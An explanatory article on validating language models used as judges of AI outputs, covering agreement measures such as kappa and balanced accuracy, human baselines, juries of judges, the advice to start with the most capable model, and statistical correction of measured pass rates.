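# Choosing a judge model by its agreement with people: starting with the strongest model, and using several judges as a jury

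## How a judge model's agreement with people is measured

A judge model, or judge for short, is a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems in place of a human annotator. Much of this output is free text, such as a summary or a reply to a customer, and no simple program can tell whether it is good. People can grade it, but they are slow and expensive, so developers use a judge and then need to know whether its grades match the ones people would have given.

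Evaluators measure a judge model's agreement with people by having people grade a sample of outputs, running the judge on the same sample, and comparing its verdicts with the people's, which are called human labels. A common rule is to start with the most capable model available, revise its instructions until its verdicts match the human labels, and only then try cheaper models. A rival proposal is to pool the verdicts of several models, as a jury does. Choosing between the two approaches requires a measure of agreement, and the several measures in use do not always rank the same approach first.

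### Three forms of grading

Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot how long they have to return a coat. The store's policy is 30 days from delivery. One system answers, "You have 60 days from delivery, and the return label is in the box." Another answers, "30 days."

In single-output grading, the judge sees the question, one answer and a rubric (the written criteria), and returns a pass or fail, or a grade on a scale. The 60-day answer is clear and complete, so a judge without access to the policy will probably pass it. In reference-based grading, the judge also gets the correct answer and only has to check whether the two match, so the 60-day answer fails. In pairwise grading, the judge sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Without the policy, it may well pick the wrong one because it is fuller.

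*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described these three forms and measured how much a reference helps. On a handful of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution in the prompt and 3 of 20 with one, even though it had written the reference itself. It wrote the reference before seeing the answers it was to grade.

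In pairwise grading, the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Recent judges still have this problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five of them on real user comparisons and found consistent verdicts on 79% to 89% of the comparisons, depending on the judge. The usual fix is to ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

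The case for judge models comes mostly from the same 2023 paper. Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions, then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter on 85% of first-part comparisons, and two human voters agreed with each other on 81%. Counting ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that a strong model agrees with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree among themselves. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the variation in agreement still matters. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better, so any agreement figure depends on how hard the sample is as well as on the judge.

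### Five numbers from one table

Take 200 outputs that people have labelled, 120 as passes and 80 as fails, and a judge that produces these verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People fail | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of outputs passed by humans that the judge also passes, here 108 / 120 = 0.90. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of outputs failed by humans that the judge also fails, here 68 / 80 = 0.85. Raw agreement is the share of all outputs on which the two verdicts match, here (108 + 68) / 200 = 0.88.

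Some of that 0.88 would arise by luck. Imagine that the judge ignored the outputs and handed out passes at random, at its usual rate of 60%. People also pass 60%. Both would say "pass" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the outputs and both would say "fail" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance agreement is 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judge gets from there towards perfection:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.75

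A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Researchers label ranges in between with words like "moderate" and "substantial", but they do not all use the same cutoffs, and the labels add little to the number.

Kappa is useful because raw agreement is very misleading when most outputs are good. Suppose 95% of outputs are good and a judge passes everything. It agrees with people 95% of the time, but its TNR is 0 because it catches none of the bad outputs. Its kappa is also 0, because chance agreement is 0.95 as well. On the same outputs, the judge from the table, with its TPR of 0.90 and TNR of 0.85, has a raw agreement of just under 0.90, which is lower than the first judge's 0.95 even though it catches most of the bad outputs.

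In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who checked a set of machine-made annotations agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every annotation was correct. The paper relies instead on an adjusted kappa of 0.853. For a two-way verdict, this adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it confirms that disagreements were rare but not that the experts could pick out the same bad annotations. The ordinary kappa suggests that they mostly could not. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median raw agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies, but whether that is good depends on what share of the outputs in each study were acceptable.

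Kappa can also mislead when most outputs belong to one class. The judge from the table scores 0.75 when 60% of outputs pass but about 0.41 when 95% pass, even with the same TPR and TNR. Those two rates don't depend on the share of outputs that pass, because each is calculated from only one class. For this reason Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by the simple average of TPR and TNR, called balanced accuracy. In one of their examples, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 outputs, 83 of which are real violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on raw agreement (0.90 to 0.85) and on kappa (0.42 to 0.38, calculated from those counts), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

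Their argument for A concerns using the judge to compare systems. If a system's true pass rate is x, the judge from the table will report a pass rate of 0.90x + 0.15(1 − x), or 0.15 + 0.75x. A real gap of ten points between two systems therefore shows up as 7.5 points. The shrinkage factor is TPR + TNR − 1, so a judge with a higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the real difference. (Here the factor equals kappa, but only because the judge happens to pass exactly as many outputs as people do.) The argument is convincing for measuring pass rates, but less so for a team that reviews every flagged output by hand and would have to check twice as many false alarms. Reporting TPR and TNR separately lets readers decide which judge suits their use.

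### Grades and rankings

Many rubrics ask for a grade from 1 to 5, and on such a scale a measure of agreement should penalise large disagreements more than small ones. When a person gives a 5, ordinary kappa treats a judge's 4 as just as wrong as a 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so the penalty is 1 for a difference of one grade, 4 for two and 16 for four. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average expected if the judge's grades were shuffled at random among the outputs. With only two grades, it equals ordinary kappa. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search results in Brazilian Portuguese, pairs of human annotators reached a QWK of 0.55 to 0.73, while most pairings of a judge with a human fell between 0.41 and 0.60. The judges tended to grade too generously, and the more generous the judge, the lower its QWK.

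Rank correlation measures only how far two sets of scores put things in the same order. Kendall's tau, a common version, takes every pair, counts how many the judge orders as people do, subtracts the number it orders the other way, and divides by the total number of pairs. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a judge that orders 34 of them correctly and 2 wrongly has a tau of 32/36, or 0.89. A judge that orders 21 correctly and 15 wrongly has a tau of 0.17. Spearman's rho, also common, replaces scores with ranks and correlates those. Neither suits grades on single outputs very well. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, point out that 100 outputs on a five-point scale must produce many ties, and statisticians dispute how rank correlations should handle them.

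Correlation of any kind is also unaffected when a judge scores every output too high or too low by the same amount. A judge that marks every output exactly one grade below the human grade correlates perfectly with people but never gives the same grade. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa.

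Whether that lean matters depends on what the judge is used for. Deciding whether to send a particular reply to a customer requires a correct verdict on that reply, but choosing between two chatbots only requires ranking them correctly, which even a mediocre judge can do. If the judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every system, the reported pass rate in the formula above, 0.15 + 0.75x, rises whenever the true rate x rises. Given enough outputs, the judge therefore ranks the systems correctly even if it gets many single verdicts wrong. If its TPR or TNR differs between systems, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the judge catches only 55% of one system's bad outputs. If that system's true pass rate is 60%, the judge reports 72% and ranks it above a rival with a true rate of 70%, for which it reports 67.5%.

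A judge's agreement with people on single outputs doesn't always predict how well it ranks models. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people and judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. One baseline was a text search that marked an answer correct if it contained the reference string. Its chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.64, yet it ranked the models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. The models ranged from small open models to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were probably not hard to rank. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) compared how well 48 judge set-ups ranked 63 systems and found that the better judges of single outputs were not always the better rankers. They attributed this to how a judge's errors are distributed across systems.

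Errors on single outputs may not cancel out when a judge ranks systems, so a judge meant for ranking needs to be checked on rankings. Han and Kim preregistered the hypothesis that such errors do cancel out and tested it on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Kappa with the users' votes was low for all five judges, from 0.05 to 0.30, partly because the study kept only comparisons in which the user had picked a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. The judges' rankings of the nine systems varied widely in how closely they matched the users' ranking, with a tau of 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. The median was 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8 that Han and Kim had set.

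### The human baseline

A judge's kappa of 0.75 is hard to interpret without the human baseline, which is how well people agree with one another on the same outputs. In *Judge's Verdict*, human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.801, so a judge at 0.75 would fall slightly short. On a task where people reach only 0.55, the same judge would agree with a typical person more than another person does.

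A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other simply by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is 2/3. The effect also occurs at realistic levels of agreement. If each person independently gives the popular verdict 90% of the time, two people agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while a judge that always gives the popular verdict agrees with a random person 90% of the time.

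This makes the 2023 result somewhat less impressive, because the 81% agreement between two people was never the highest score a judge could reach. When Zheng and colleagues scored everyone against the majority of human votes, GPT-4 got 85% and an individual human got 90%. With ties counted, the gap widened to 67% against 81%. These figures favor the humans instead, since each person's own vote counted toward the majority. A fair comparison leaves one person out and measures whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a statistical test on this idea, which needs the same people to label every output.

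*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. The test draws several human labels for each output, swaps one of them for the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. With a standard step-by-step prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset. With the best of five prompting techniques for each, they passed in 95. Whether replacing a human annotator was justified depended mainly on the task.

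A baseline averaged over a whole sample can also hide where the judge goes wrong. Elangovan and colleagues took a set of sentence pairs for which five people had each decided whether one sentence followed from the other, and split it by how much the people agreed. Overall, the judge, an early Claude model, seemed to match the human majority (0.72) about as well as people matched each other (0.70), on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. On the most disputed pairs, the judge looked far better than people, scoring 0.37 against their 0.04. But when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, even a random third verdict will match one of them. On the 58% of pairs where all five people gave the same answer, the judge scored only 0.83. Comparing it with people there is a little unfair, because these pairs were selected for perfect human agreement, but they are also the cases where a differing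 verdict is hardest to excuse as a matter of taste.

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people did the grading. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that both three experts and five crowdworkers had graded. The same judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' grades and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. One crowdworker's grades had a correlation of 0.62 with those of the rest, so the crowdworkers were not grading at random. For experts the figure was 0.76, though they had seen each other's first-round grades before finalizing their own. Each group was consistent within itself, but the two seem to have been measuring different things. Larger judges agreed more closely with the experts but no more closely with the crowdworkers. A team that wants a judge to stand in for its specialists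 should collect labels from specialists.

### What to compare a jury with

A jury is a set of judge models that grade the same outputs separately, plus a rule for combining their verdicts, such as a majority vote, an average or a median. The models in it are its members. The claim that a jury "agrees better with people" is incomplete without a baseline, which can be the average member, the best member (the one that agrees best with the human labels), or a larger judge outside the jury.

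A jury can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. If three judges are right 95%, 70% and 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89% of the time. That is above their average of 78% but below the best judge's 95%, because the two weaker judges can outvote the strong one. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, which usually reduces the gain from voting.

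*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), the paper that popularised the idea, includes a case where the jury agreed with people more than its average member did, but slightly less than its best member. On one set of trivia-style questions, the three small judges had kappas of 0.815, 0.833 and 0.873 with human labels, an average of 0.840. The jury's kappa was 0.867, which was also higher than the 0.830 of GPT-4, a larger judge outside the jury. On two other question sets, the jury agreed with people more than any of its members did. Han and Kim's jury of five newer models also fell between its average and best members, with a kappa of 0.267 for the majority vote, about 0.21 for the average member and 0.302 for the best.

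A single judge outside the jury can also agree with people more often than the jury does. In *GuessArena* (2025), a majority vote of several models matched human labels on 90.58% of 1,200 outputs. Jury members such as Qwen2.5-72B scored lower individually, at 88.33%, but GPT-4o, which was not on the jury, reached 92.33%.

The right comparison for a jury depends on whether the team has human labels. Without them, the team can't tell which member is best and would otherwise have to choose a single judge more or less blindly, so a jury that beats its average member has some value. With labels, the team can find the best member and use it alone at a fraction of the cost, so the jury has to beat that member. The team should pick the best member on one set of labels and score it on another, since the top judge on any one sample probably owes part of its lead to luck.

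## The rule of starting with the most capable model, step by step

Once a team can measure how well a judge agrees with people, the usual advice is to start with the most capable model available. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommend this in *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025). They tell developers to get close agreement with human labels first and worry about cost afterwards. Their current FAQ, *AI Evals*, adds that a powerful model can make the judge's prompt easier to develop. Once the prompt works, developers should try smaller models and measure how much accuracy they lose.

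OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* likewise advises developers to grade with the most capable model if they can, and to scale up its use once it consistently agrees with human annotators. Its example of a capable model is o3, which is long out of date, and OpenAI now lists the page under its legacy products. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, from Google's 2026 course for web developers, is less committed to this order and suggests starting with a larger model and scaling down, "or the other way round". The course uses Gemini 3 Flash, which Google chose for speed as well as reasoning.

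None of these guides reports an experiment that compares starting large with starting small. Husain and Shankar call their answers "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". When readers asked in 2024 whether small models could be judges, Husain answered "potentially", having only ever used large ones. The rule therefore rests on experience and on an argument about where disagreements come from. Only experiments can settle whether the most capable model agrees most closely with people.

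### The procedure

The team should first check whether ordinary code can grade the output. If an assistant is supposed to add a contact to an address book, a program can check that exactly one matching record exists, so the team doesn't need a judge or any human labels.

For failures that code can't detect, the team writes one narrow pass-or-fail question per judge. Husain and Shankar say the most common mistake is to make one judge look for too many kinds of error. For the store's chatbot, "Does the reply state the return policy correctly?" is a better question than "Is this a good reply?" Google's example app writes a motto and picks colours for a company. Three separate judges check the motto's fit with the brand, the motto's toxicity and the colours' fit. For a gym that asked for an aggressive tone, "Lift big or be a loser" passes on brand fit, because that judge's prompt leaves insults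 to the toxicity judge.

Next, someone who knows the subject labels a sample of outputs. Husain (2024), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, recommends finding the one person whose opinion of the product counts most, such as a lawyer for a legal tool. This expert passes or fails each output and writes a critique explaining why, in enough detail for a new employee to understand. A judge can learn from "The reply gives 60 days, but the policy is 30 days from delivery", but not from "Bad answer". The best critiques go into the judge's prompt as worked examples. Husain calls this method "critique shadowing".

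In *Build an expert judge*, Google prefers to use three experts and take their majority verdict as the label. It waits to align the judge until the experts agree with one another at a kappa of at least 0.61. Using a single expert is faster and avoids conflicting labels, but the judge inherits that person's biases, and the team has no human baseline to compare the judge with. As a partial remedy, Google has a lone expert relabel a random tenth of the sample a week later without seeing the old labels.

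Google also suggests letting a model draft the labels for experts to correct. This is faster, but it seems a bad idea for labels later used to measure a judge. Experts may approve a plausible draft without checking it carefully, and the judge then scores well for agreeing with another model. Husain and Shankar want people to review at least 30 outputs themselves before an AI agent suggests anything, because its guesses can bias them.

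The team then splits the labelled outputs. Husain and Shankar put 10% to 20% into a pool of examples for the prompt, 40% to 45% into a development set and the rest into a test set. With 200 labels, that could mean 30, 85 and 85. The team runs the judge on the development set and reads the disagreements, with the expert's critique next to the judge's explanation. In the store's case, they might look like this:

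| What the team finds | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The judge passed "60 days" without having seen the policy | Missing information | Add the policy to the prompt |
| The judge failed "30 days" for omitting "from delivery", and the expert passed it | A gap in the rubric | Have the expert decide, and write the decision down |
| The expert failed one reply and passed a nearly identical one | An inconsistent label | Have the expert relabel both |
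| The judge had the policy and a clear rule, and still got it wrong | The model | Add an example or try another model |

Husain and Shankar advise reading some disagreements by hand before giving the prompt to an automatic tuner, a program that tries changes to the prompt and keeps those that raise agreement. A tuner can't detect that the policy is missing or that a label is wrong, so it will search for wording that makes up for the problem.

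Correcting labels can inflate the judge's agreement score. If the expert rechecks only the labels that differ from the judge's verdicts, every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the score can only rise. A fairer check also includes some outputs on which the expert and the judge already agree. On the test set, the expert should settle the labels without seeing the judge's verdicts.

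When the judge reaches its target on the development set, the team runs it once on the test set. *Validate Evaluator*, Husain's checklist for coding agents, sets the target at a TPR and TNR above 90%. A much lower score on the test set suggests that the team has overfitted the prompt to the particular outputs in the development set. If the team then revises the judge, it needs a fresh test set to measure it again.

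In *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, Google aims for about 85% raw agreement on 30 to 50 outputs. It then recommends a bootstrap test, followed by a "final exam" on 20 new outputs. The bootstrap test scores the judge on ten random samples of 30 outputs, drawn from the original set with repeats allowed. Google treats large swings in the score as a sign of an unreliable judge. But a judge with 85% agreement will typically swing by six or seven points on samples this small, however good its prompt is. The bootstrap test also can't reveal overfitting, because it reuses the outputs that shaped the prompt. The final exam can, though 20 outputs will expose only a severe case.

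In October 2026, Google also published a method for auditing judges already in use, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The method is to run the judge repeatedly on the same outputs to see whether its scores change, compare it with experts using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa, and run at least two different models to see where they disagree. The comparison with experts matters most, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, and two judges can make the same mistake.

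In their current FAQ, Husain and Shankar count a failure as the "positive" result, and so does Google. Their true positive rate, or recall, is therefore the share of bad outputs that the judge catches. This can confuse readers, because the same share is the TNR when a pass counts as positive.

### The Honeycomb case

Husain's main example of the method comes from Honeycomb, a company that sells tools for monitoring software. Its Query Assistant turned requests in plain English into database queries, and Husain needed a judge that could tell good queries from bad ones. The expert was Phillip Carter, who worked at Honeycomb.

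The judge's prompt contained a description of the query language, some guidelines, and examples with critiques by Carter. In one example, a user asked for the slowest trace. A trace is the record of a single request as it passes through a system. The assistant's query found the longest duration but didn't group the results by trace, so it showed how the maximum changed over time instead of identifying the slowest trace. Carter explained this in the critique and marked the query as bad. The judge had to write its own critique before giving a verdict.

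Husain then sent Carter a spreadsheet with each request, its query, and the judge's critique and verdict. Carter filled in his own critiques, and Husain used the differences to revise the prompt. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time. About half the queries were failures, so 90% agreement works out to a kappa of about 0.80.

It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the prompt. Carter said that seeing the judge's reasoning "made me realize I wasn't being consistent" about certain edge cases, so he may have changed his labels to agree with the judge while the judge was being revised to agree with him. This probably made the labels better, but it also means that the 90% wasn't measured against a fixed standard, and Husain mentions no separate test set for it. The case is good evidence for critiques and repeated revision. But Husain didn't compare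 the judge with a weaker model, so the case is little evidence on whether the judge had to be the strongest model available.

### Does the reasoning hold up?

The argument for starting with the strongest model has three premises: using a strong model rules out a weak judge as the explanation for disagreement with people, the human labels remain useful after the model is replaced, and a cheaper judge can be tested later.

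The first premise is about saving the team's time. Of the four causes in the table above, only the last is a limitation of the model. A very capable judge makes that cause less likely, so the team can focus on its own prompt, rubric and labels. With a weak judge, the team might spend days rewording instructions that were already fine.

Some disagreements would remain however capable the model was, because two people can mean different things by the same words. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that generated checks for a model's outputs and compared them with the user's grades. The task was to list well-known people and things mentioned in tweets, and everyone wanted a rule against hashtags. One participant meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the output shouldn't list Nike. Another wanted Nike listed without the hash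 sign. GPT-4 gave both of them the same check, a search for the hash character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

This example supports looking at the rubric first, but it weakens the case for the strongest model. If unstated criteria cause most of the disagreements, a mid-sized model would reveal them too. A strong model is less likely to make mistakes of its own, but it can still make them. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, found that a high general rating did not predict how well a model caught bad outputs.

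A strong model can also hide a gap in the rubric by filling it the way the expert would. Suppose the rubric only says that the return period must be correct, and a reply says "about a month". A strong judge might accept this, as the expert would, so the team never writes a rule for approximate answers. The gap then shows up when a cheaper judge rejects such an answer. Running a second strong model from another developer is a partial safeguard. If both models disagree with the expert in the same way, the rubric or the label is worth checking, although models do share mistakes.

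The claim that labels outlast the model is true for the judge model. As Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a team that changes its judge can run the new one on the existing labelled outputs without any new human work. This is valuable because judges change often. Google tells teams to realign whenever they update the underlying model, and a team that already has labels can start by running the judge again.

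Labels become less reliable when the product or the expert's standards change. Shankar and colleagues saw standards change within a single session of at most 40 minutes, and named the effect "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

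Nine people trying an unfamiliar tool can't show how common this is, and the models they were grading are now very old. Shankar and colleagues doubted that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and any change to the product or its model brings new outputs. That's plausible, but their study was too short to test it. Carter's remark about edge cases suggests that experienced experts are affected too.

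Because of drift, a team should record which version of the rubric each label was given under. A label given under the first version is not a fair test of a judge that follows the third. After a substantial change to the rubric, the expert should relabel the affected outputs, including those in the test set. Husain and Shankar also recommend reviewing some outputs before writing a detailed rubric, so that much of the drift happens before the expert gives the labels used to test the judge.

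### Moving to a cheaper judge

The last premise, that a cheaper judge can wait, is correct, but it doesn't follow that it should wait. Running five judges on a development set of 85 outputs takes 425 short calls, which cost very little compared with an expert's time. A team can therefore include a small model from the first day and see how far behind it is. If the small model reaches the target, the team can stop there, which is the "other way round" that Google allows. Starting with the strongest model matters most when the team only has time to read one judge's disagreements closely.

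Cost matters during development if the team uses an automatic tuner, which may need hundreds or thousands of verdicts. It matters more once the judge is grading every output of a busy product. Husain and Shankar advise measuring how much accuracy each cheaper option loses on the team's own labels. Their options include small classifiers that aren't large language models.

Suppose the strong judge has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.85, and a cheaper one has 0.88 and 0.75. On 10,000 outputs a day, 1,000 of them bad, the strong judge misses 150 bad outputs and wrongly flags 900 good ones. The cheaper judge misses 250 and wrongly flags 1,080. The saving is probably worth the extra errors if the failures are clumsy sentences, but it may not be if they are wrong refunds.

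The comparison is unfair to the cheaper judge if the team wrote the prompt to correct the strong judge's mistakes. The cheaper judge may need explicit rules that the strong one inferred, so the team should revise the prompt for it over a few rounds. The team should use the development set for these revisions and for choosing among the cheaper candidates, then run only the winner on the test set.

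Google also suggests using a fast judge for daily checks and a powerful one before a release. This is sensible, but the two judges' raw pass rates aren't comparable. If half of a system's outputs are good, the pass rate is 52.5% with the strong judge in the example and 56.5% with the cheaper one. A team that switched from the strong judge to the cheaper one without accounting for this difference would think its product had improved by four points.

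### Correcting a measured pass rate

A team that knows its judge's TPR and TNR can correct for this distortion. The correction starts from the earlier formula for the pass rate a judge reports, written here for any judge:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With a TPR of 0.90, a TNR of 0.85 and an observed pass rate of 70%, the true rate is 0.55 / 0.75, or about 73%. At that rate, 73.3 of every 100 outputs are good. The judge passes 66 of those and 4 of the 26.7 bad ones, which matches the observed 70%.

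Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. They show that the raw rate is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. For the judge in the example, the raw rate is too high when the true pass rate is below 60% and too low when it is above 60%. A system with a true pass rate of 30% gets a raw rate of 37.5%, and one with a true pass rate of 90% gets 82.5%.

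The correction removes the bias but increases the uncertainty. If the 70% comes from 1,000 outputs, the usual 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%, but that interval assumes the judge's verdicts are correct. If the team estimated the TPR from 120 human passes and the TNR from 80 human fails, the method of Lee and colleagues gives an interval of roughly 66% to 81% for the true rate. Grading more outputs with the judge would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. *judgy*, a free software library from Husain and Shankar's course, calculates the corrected rate and an interval.

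Since TPR and TNR don't depend on the share of outputs that pass, a team can label equal numbers of good and bad outputs even if 95% of its real outputs are good. But the labeled outputs have to be as hard to judge as the real ones. If the bad outputs in the sample are mostly obvious, perhaps because someone made them up, the measured TNR will be higher than the judge's TNR on the subtler failures in real use.

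The formula fails when the judge is poor. If TPR and TNR add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so the denominator is zero and the observed rate can't be used to estimate the true rate. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula greatly magnifies small errors. An error of three points in the observed rate becomes four points in the corrected rate if the sum is 1.75, but 20 points if it is 1.15. The formula can also give impossible answers. An observed rate of 10% with the judge above gives a true rate of about −7%, which means the estimated TNR is wrong for these outputs or the sample was too small.

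It can also fail when a team compares two systems, because the judge may be better at grading one than the other. Fiedler tested this on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The TPR and TNR of the judge, Mistral Large, added up to 1.38 on Qwen's answers but only 1.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of rates made the error larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% interval, 19 to 49 points behind, did not include the true difference.

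Using separate rates for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler got the best results from a different method, which starts with the human pass rate on a labelled sample of each model's own outputs. It then adjusts that rate based on the difference between the judge's pass rates on the sample and on the remaining outputs. The adjustment is smaller for a worse judge, and with a useless judge the estimate uses only the human labels. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but still overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

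A team comparing systems therefore needs some human labels for each one, and should calculate the judge's TPR and TNR separately for each before applying the same correction to all of them. Even if the rates are similar, a shared correction can still be wrong about which system is better when their scores are close. On maths questions, the judge's rates for the two models weren't clearly different and the models were almost tied, but the shared correction put Gemma about nine points behind.

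## How many human labels are needed to pick the right judge

A development set of 85 outputs may contain only 20 failures. If a judge catches 17 of them, its measured TNR is 0.85, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95. The judge might catch nearly every bad output or miss more than a third of them. If another judge catches 16, just one fewer, its measured TNR is five points lower, at 0.80.

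More labels narrow the interval, but slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many:

| Human fails | Caught by the judge | 95% interval for the TNR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| 80 | 68 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| 400 | 340 | 0.81 to 0.88 |

The number of fails matters here, not the total number of labels. If 5% of outputs are bad, a random sample needs about 400 labels to contain 20 fails. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) shows how high agreement can mislead when fails are rare. The models checked sentence pairs from a grammar benchmark, where about one pair in 18 deserved a flag. Their agreement with the human majority was 0.937 to 0.953, slightly above that of a panel of five people. Yet they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs they should have flagged, while a single person caught 47%. In one comparison with only 19 such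 pairs, the best model scored 0.077 below a three-person panel on F1, a measure that combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of flags that are right. The interval ran from 0.304 below to 0.150 above, too wide to tell whether the model or the panel was better.

Studies rarely justify the number of labels they use to check a judge, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). Sometimes the number is all the experts have time for. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) worked on judges for old programming languages such as COBOL. Experts in these languages are scarce, and the study had as few as 25 labelled samples per model. A judge that matches the expert on 20 of 25 samples has an agreement of 0.80, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.91.

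### Telling two judges apart

When two judges grade the same outputs, only the outputs they disagree on help show which judge is better. Suppose they disagree on five of the 20 fails, and judge A is right on all five. If the judges were equally good, one of them would win 5–0 by luck one time in 16. A 6–0 win would happen one time in 32, which is below the usual 5% threshold. On 20 fails, a judge therefore needs a lead of at least six outputs, or 30 percentage points, before the team can rule out luck by that standard.

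A real gap of five points, such as between true negative rates of 0.85 and 0.80, takes far more labels to detect. If the two judges give different verdicts on 15% of the outputs that people labeled as fails, the team needs about 470 of these fails for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the judges make their mistakes independently, they differ more often and the number rises to about 900. Few teams will label that many fails to choose between two judges.

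The team can compare the two judges with fewer labels by running both on a large set of unlabelled outputs and asking the expert to label only outputs on which they differ. Suppose they differ on 200 of 2,000 outputs. The expert labels a random 100 of those, without seeing which judge gave which verdict, and agrees with A on 62. A's raw agreement with the expert is then higher than B's by 10% × (0.62 − 0.38), or 2.4 points, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 4.2 points. A random sample of all outputs would need about 1,000 labels for the same precision, because the judges differ on only one output in ten. The team still needs such a sample to measure how good either judge is, since both may be wrong on the 1,800 outputs where they agree.

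### Why the winner looks too good

Choosing the top scorer among many judges adds an upward bias to its measured score. Suppose ten judges all have a true TNR of exactly 0.80 and make their mistakes independently. On 20 fails, each catches 16 on average, but there is a 90% chance that at least one catches 18 or more. The top scorer's measured TNR averages about 0.93, which is 13 points too high, even though the judge is no better than the other nine. With 200 fails, the top scorer's measured TNR would still average about 0.84.

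Real judges share many mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and the exaggeration is smaller. Some remains, and it also grows with the number of prompts the team tries, because each new version of a prompt is another candidate.

Holding back a test set removes the exaggeration from the reported agreement, but it doesn't improve the choice of judge. If the candidates' agreement with people differs by only a few outputs, the team can't tell from the labels which is best and may as well take the cheapest.

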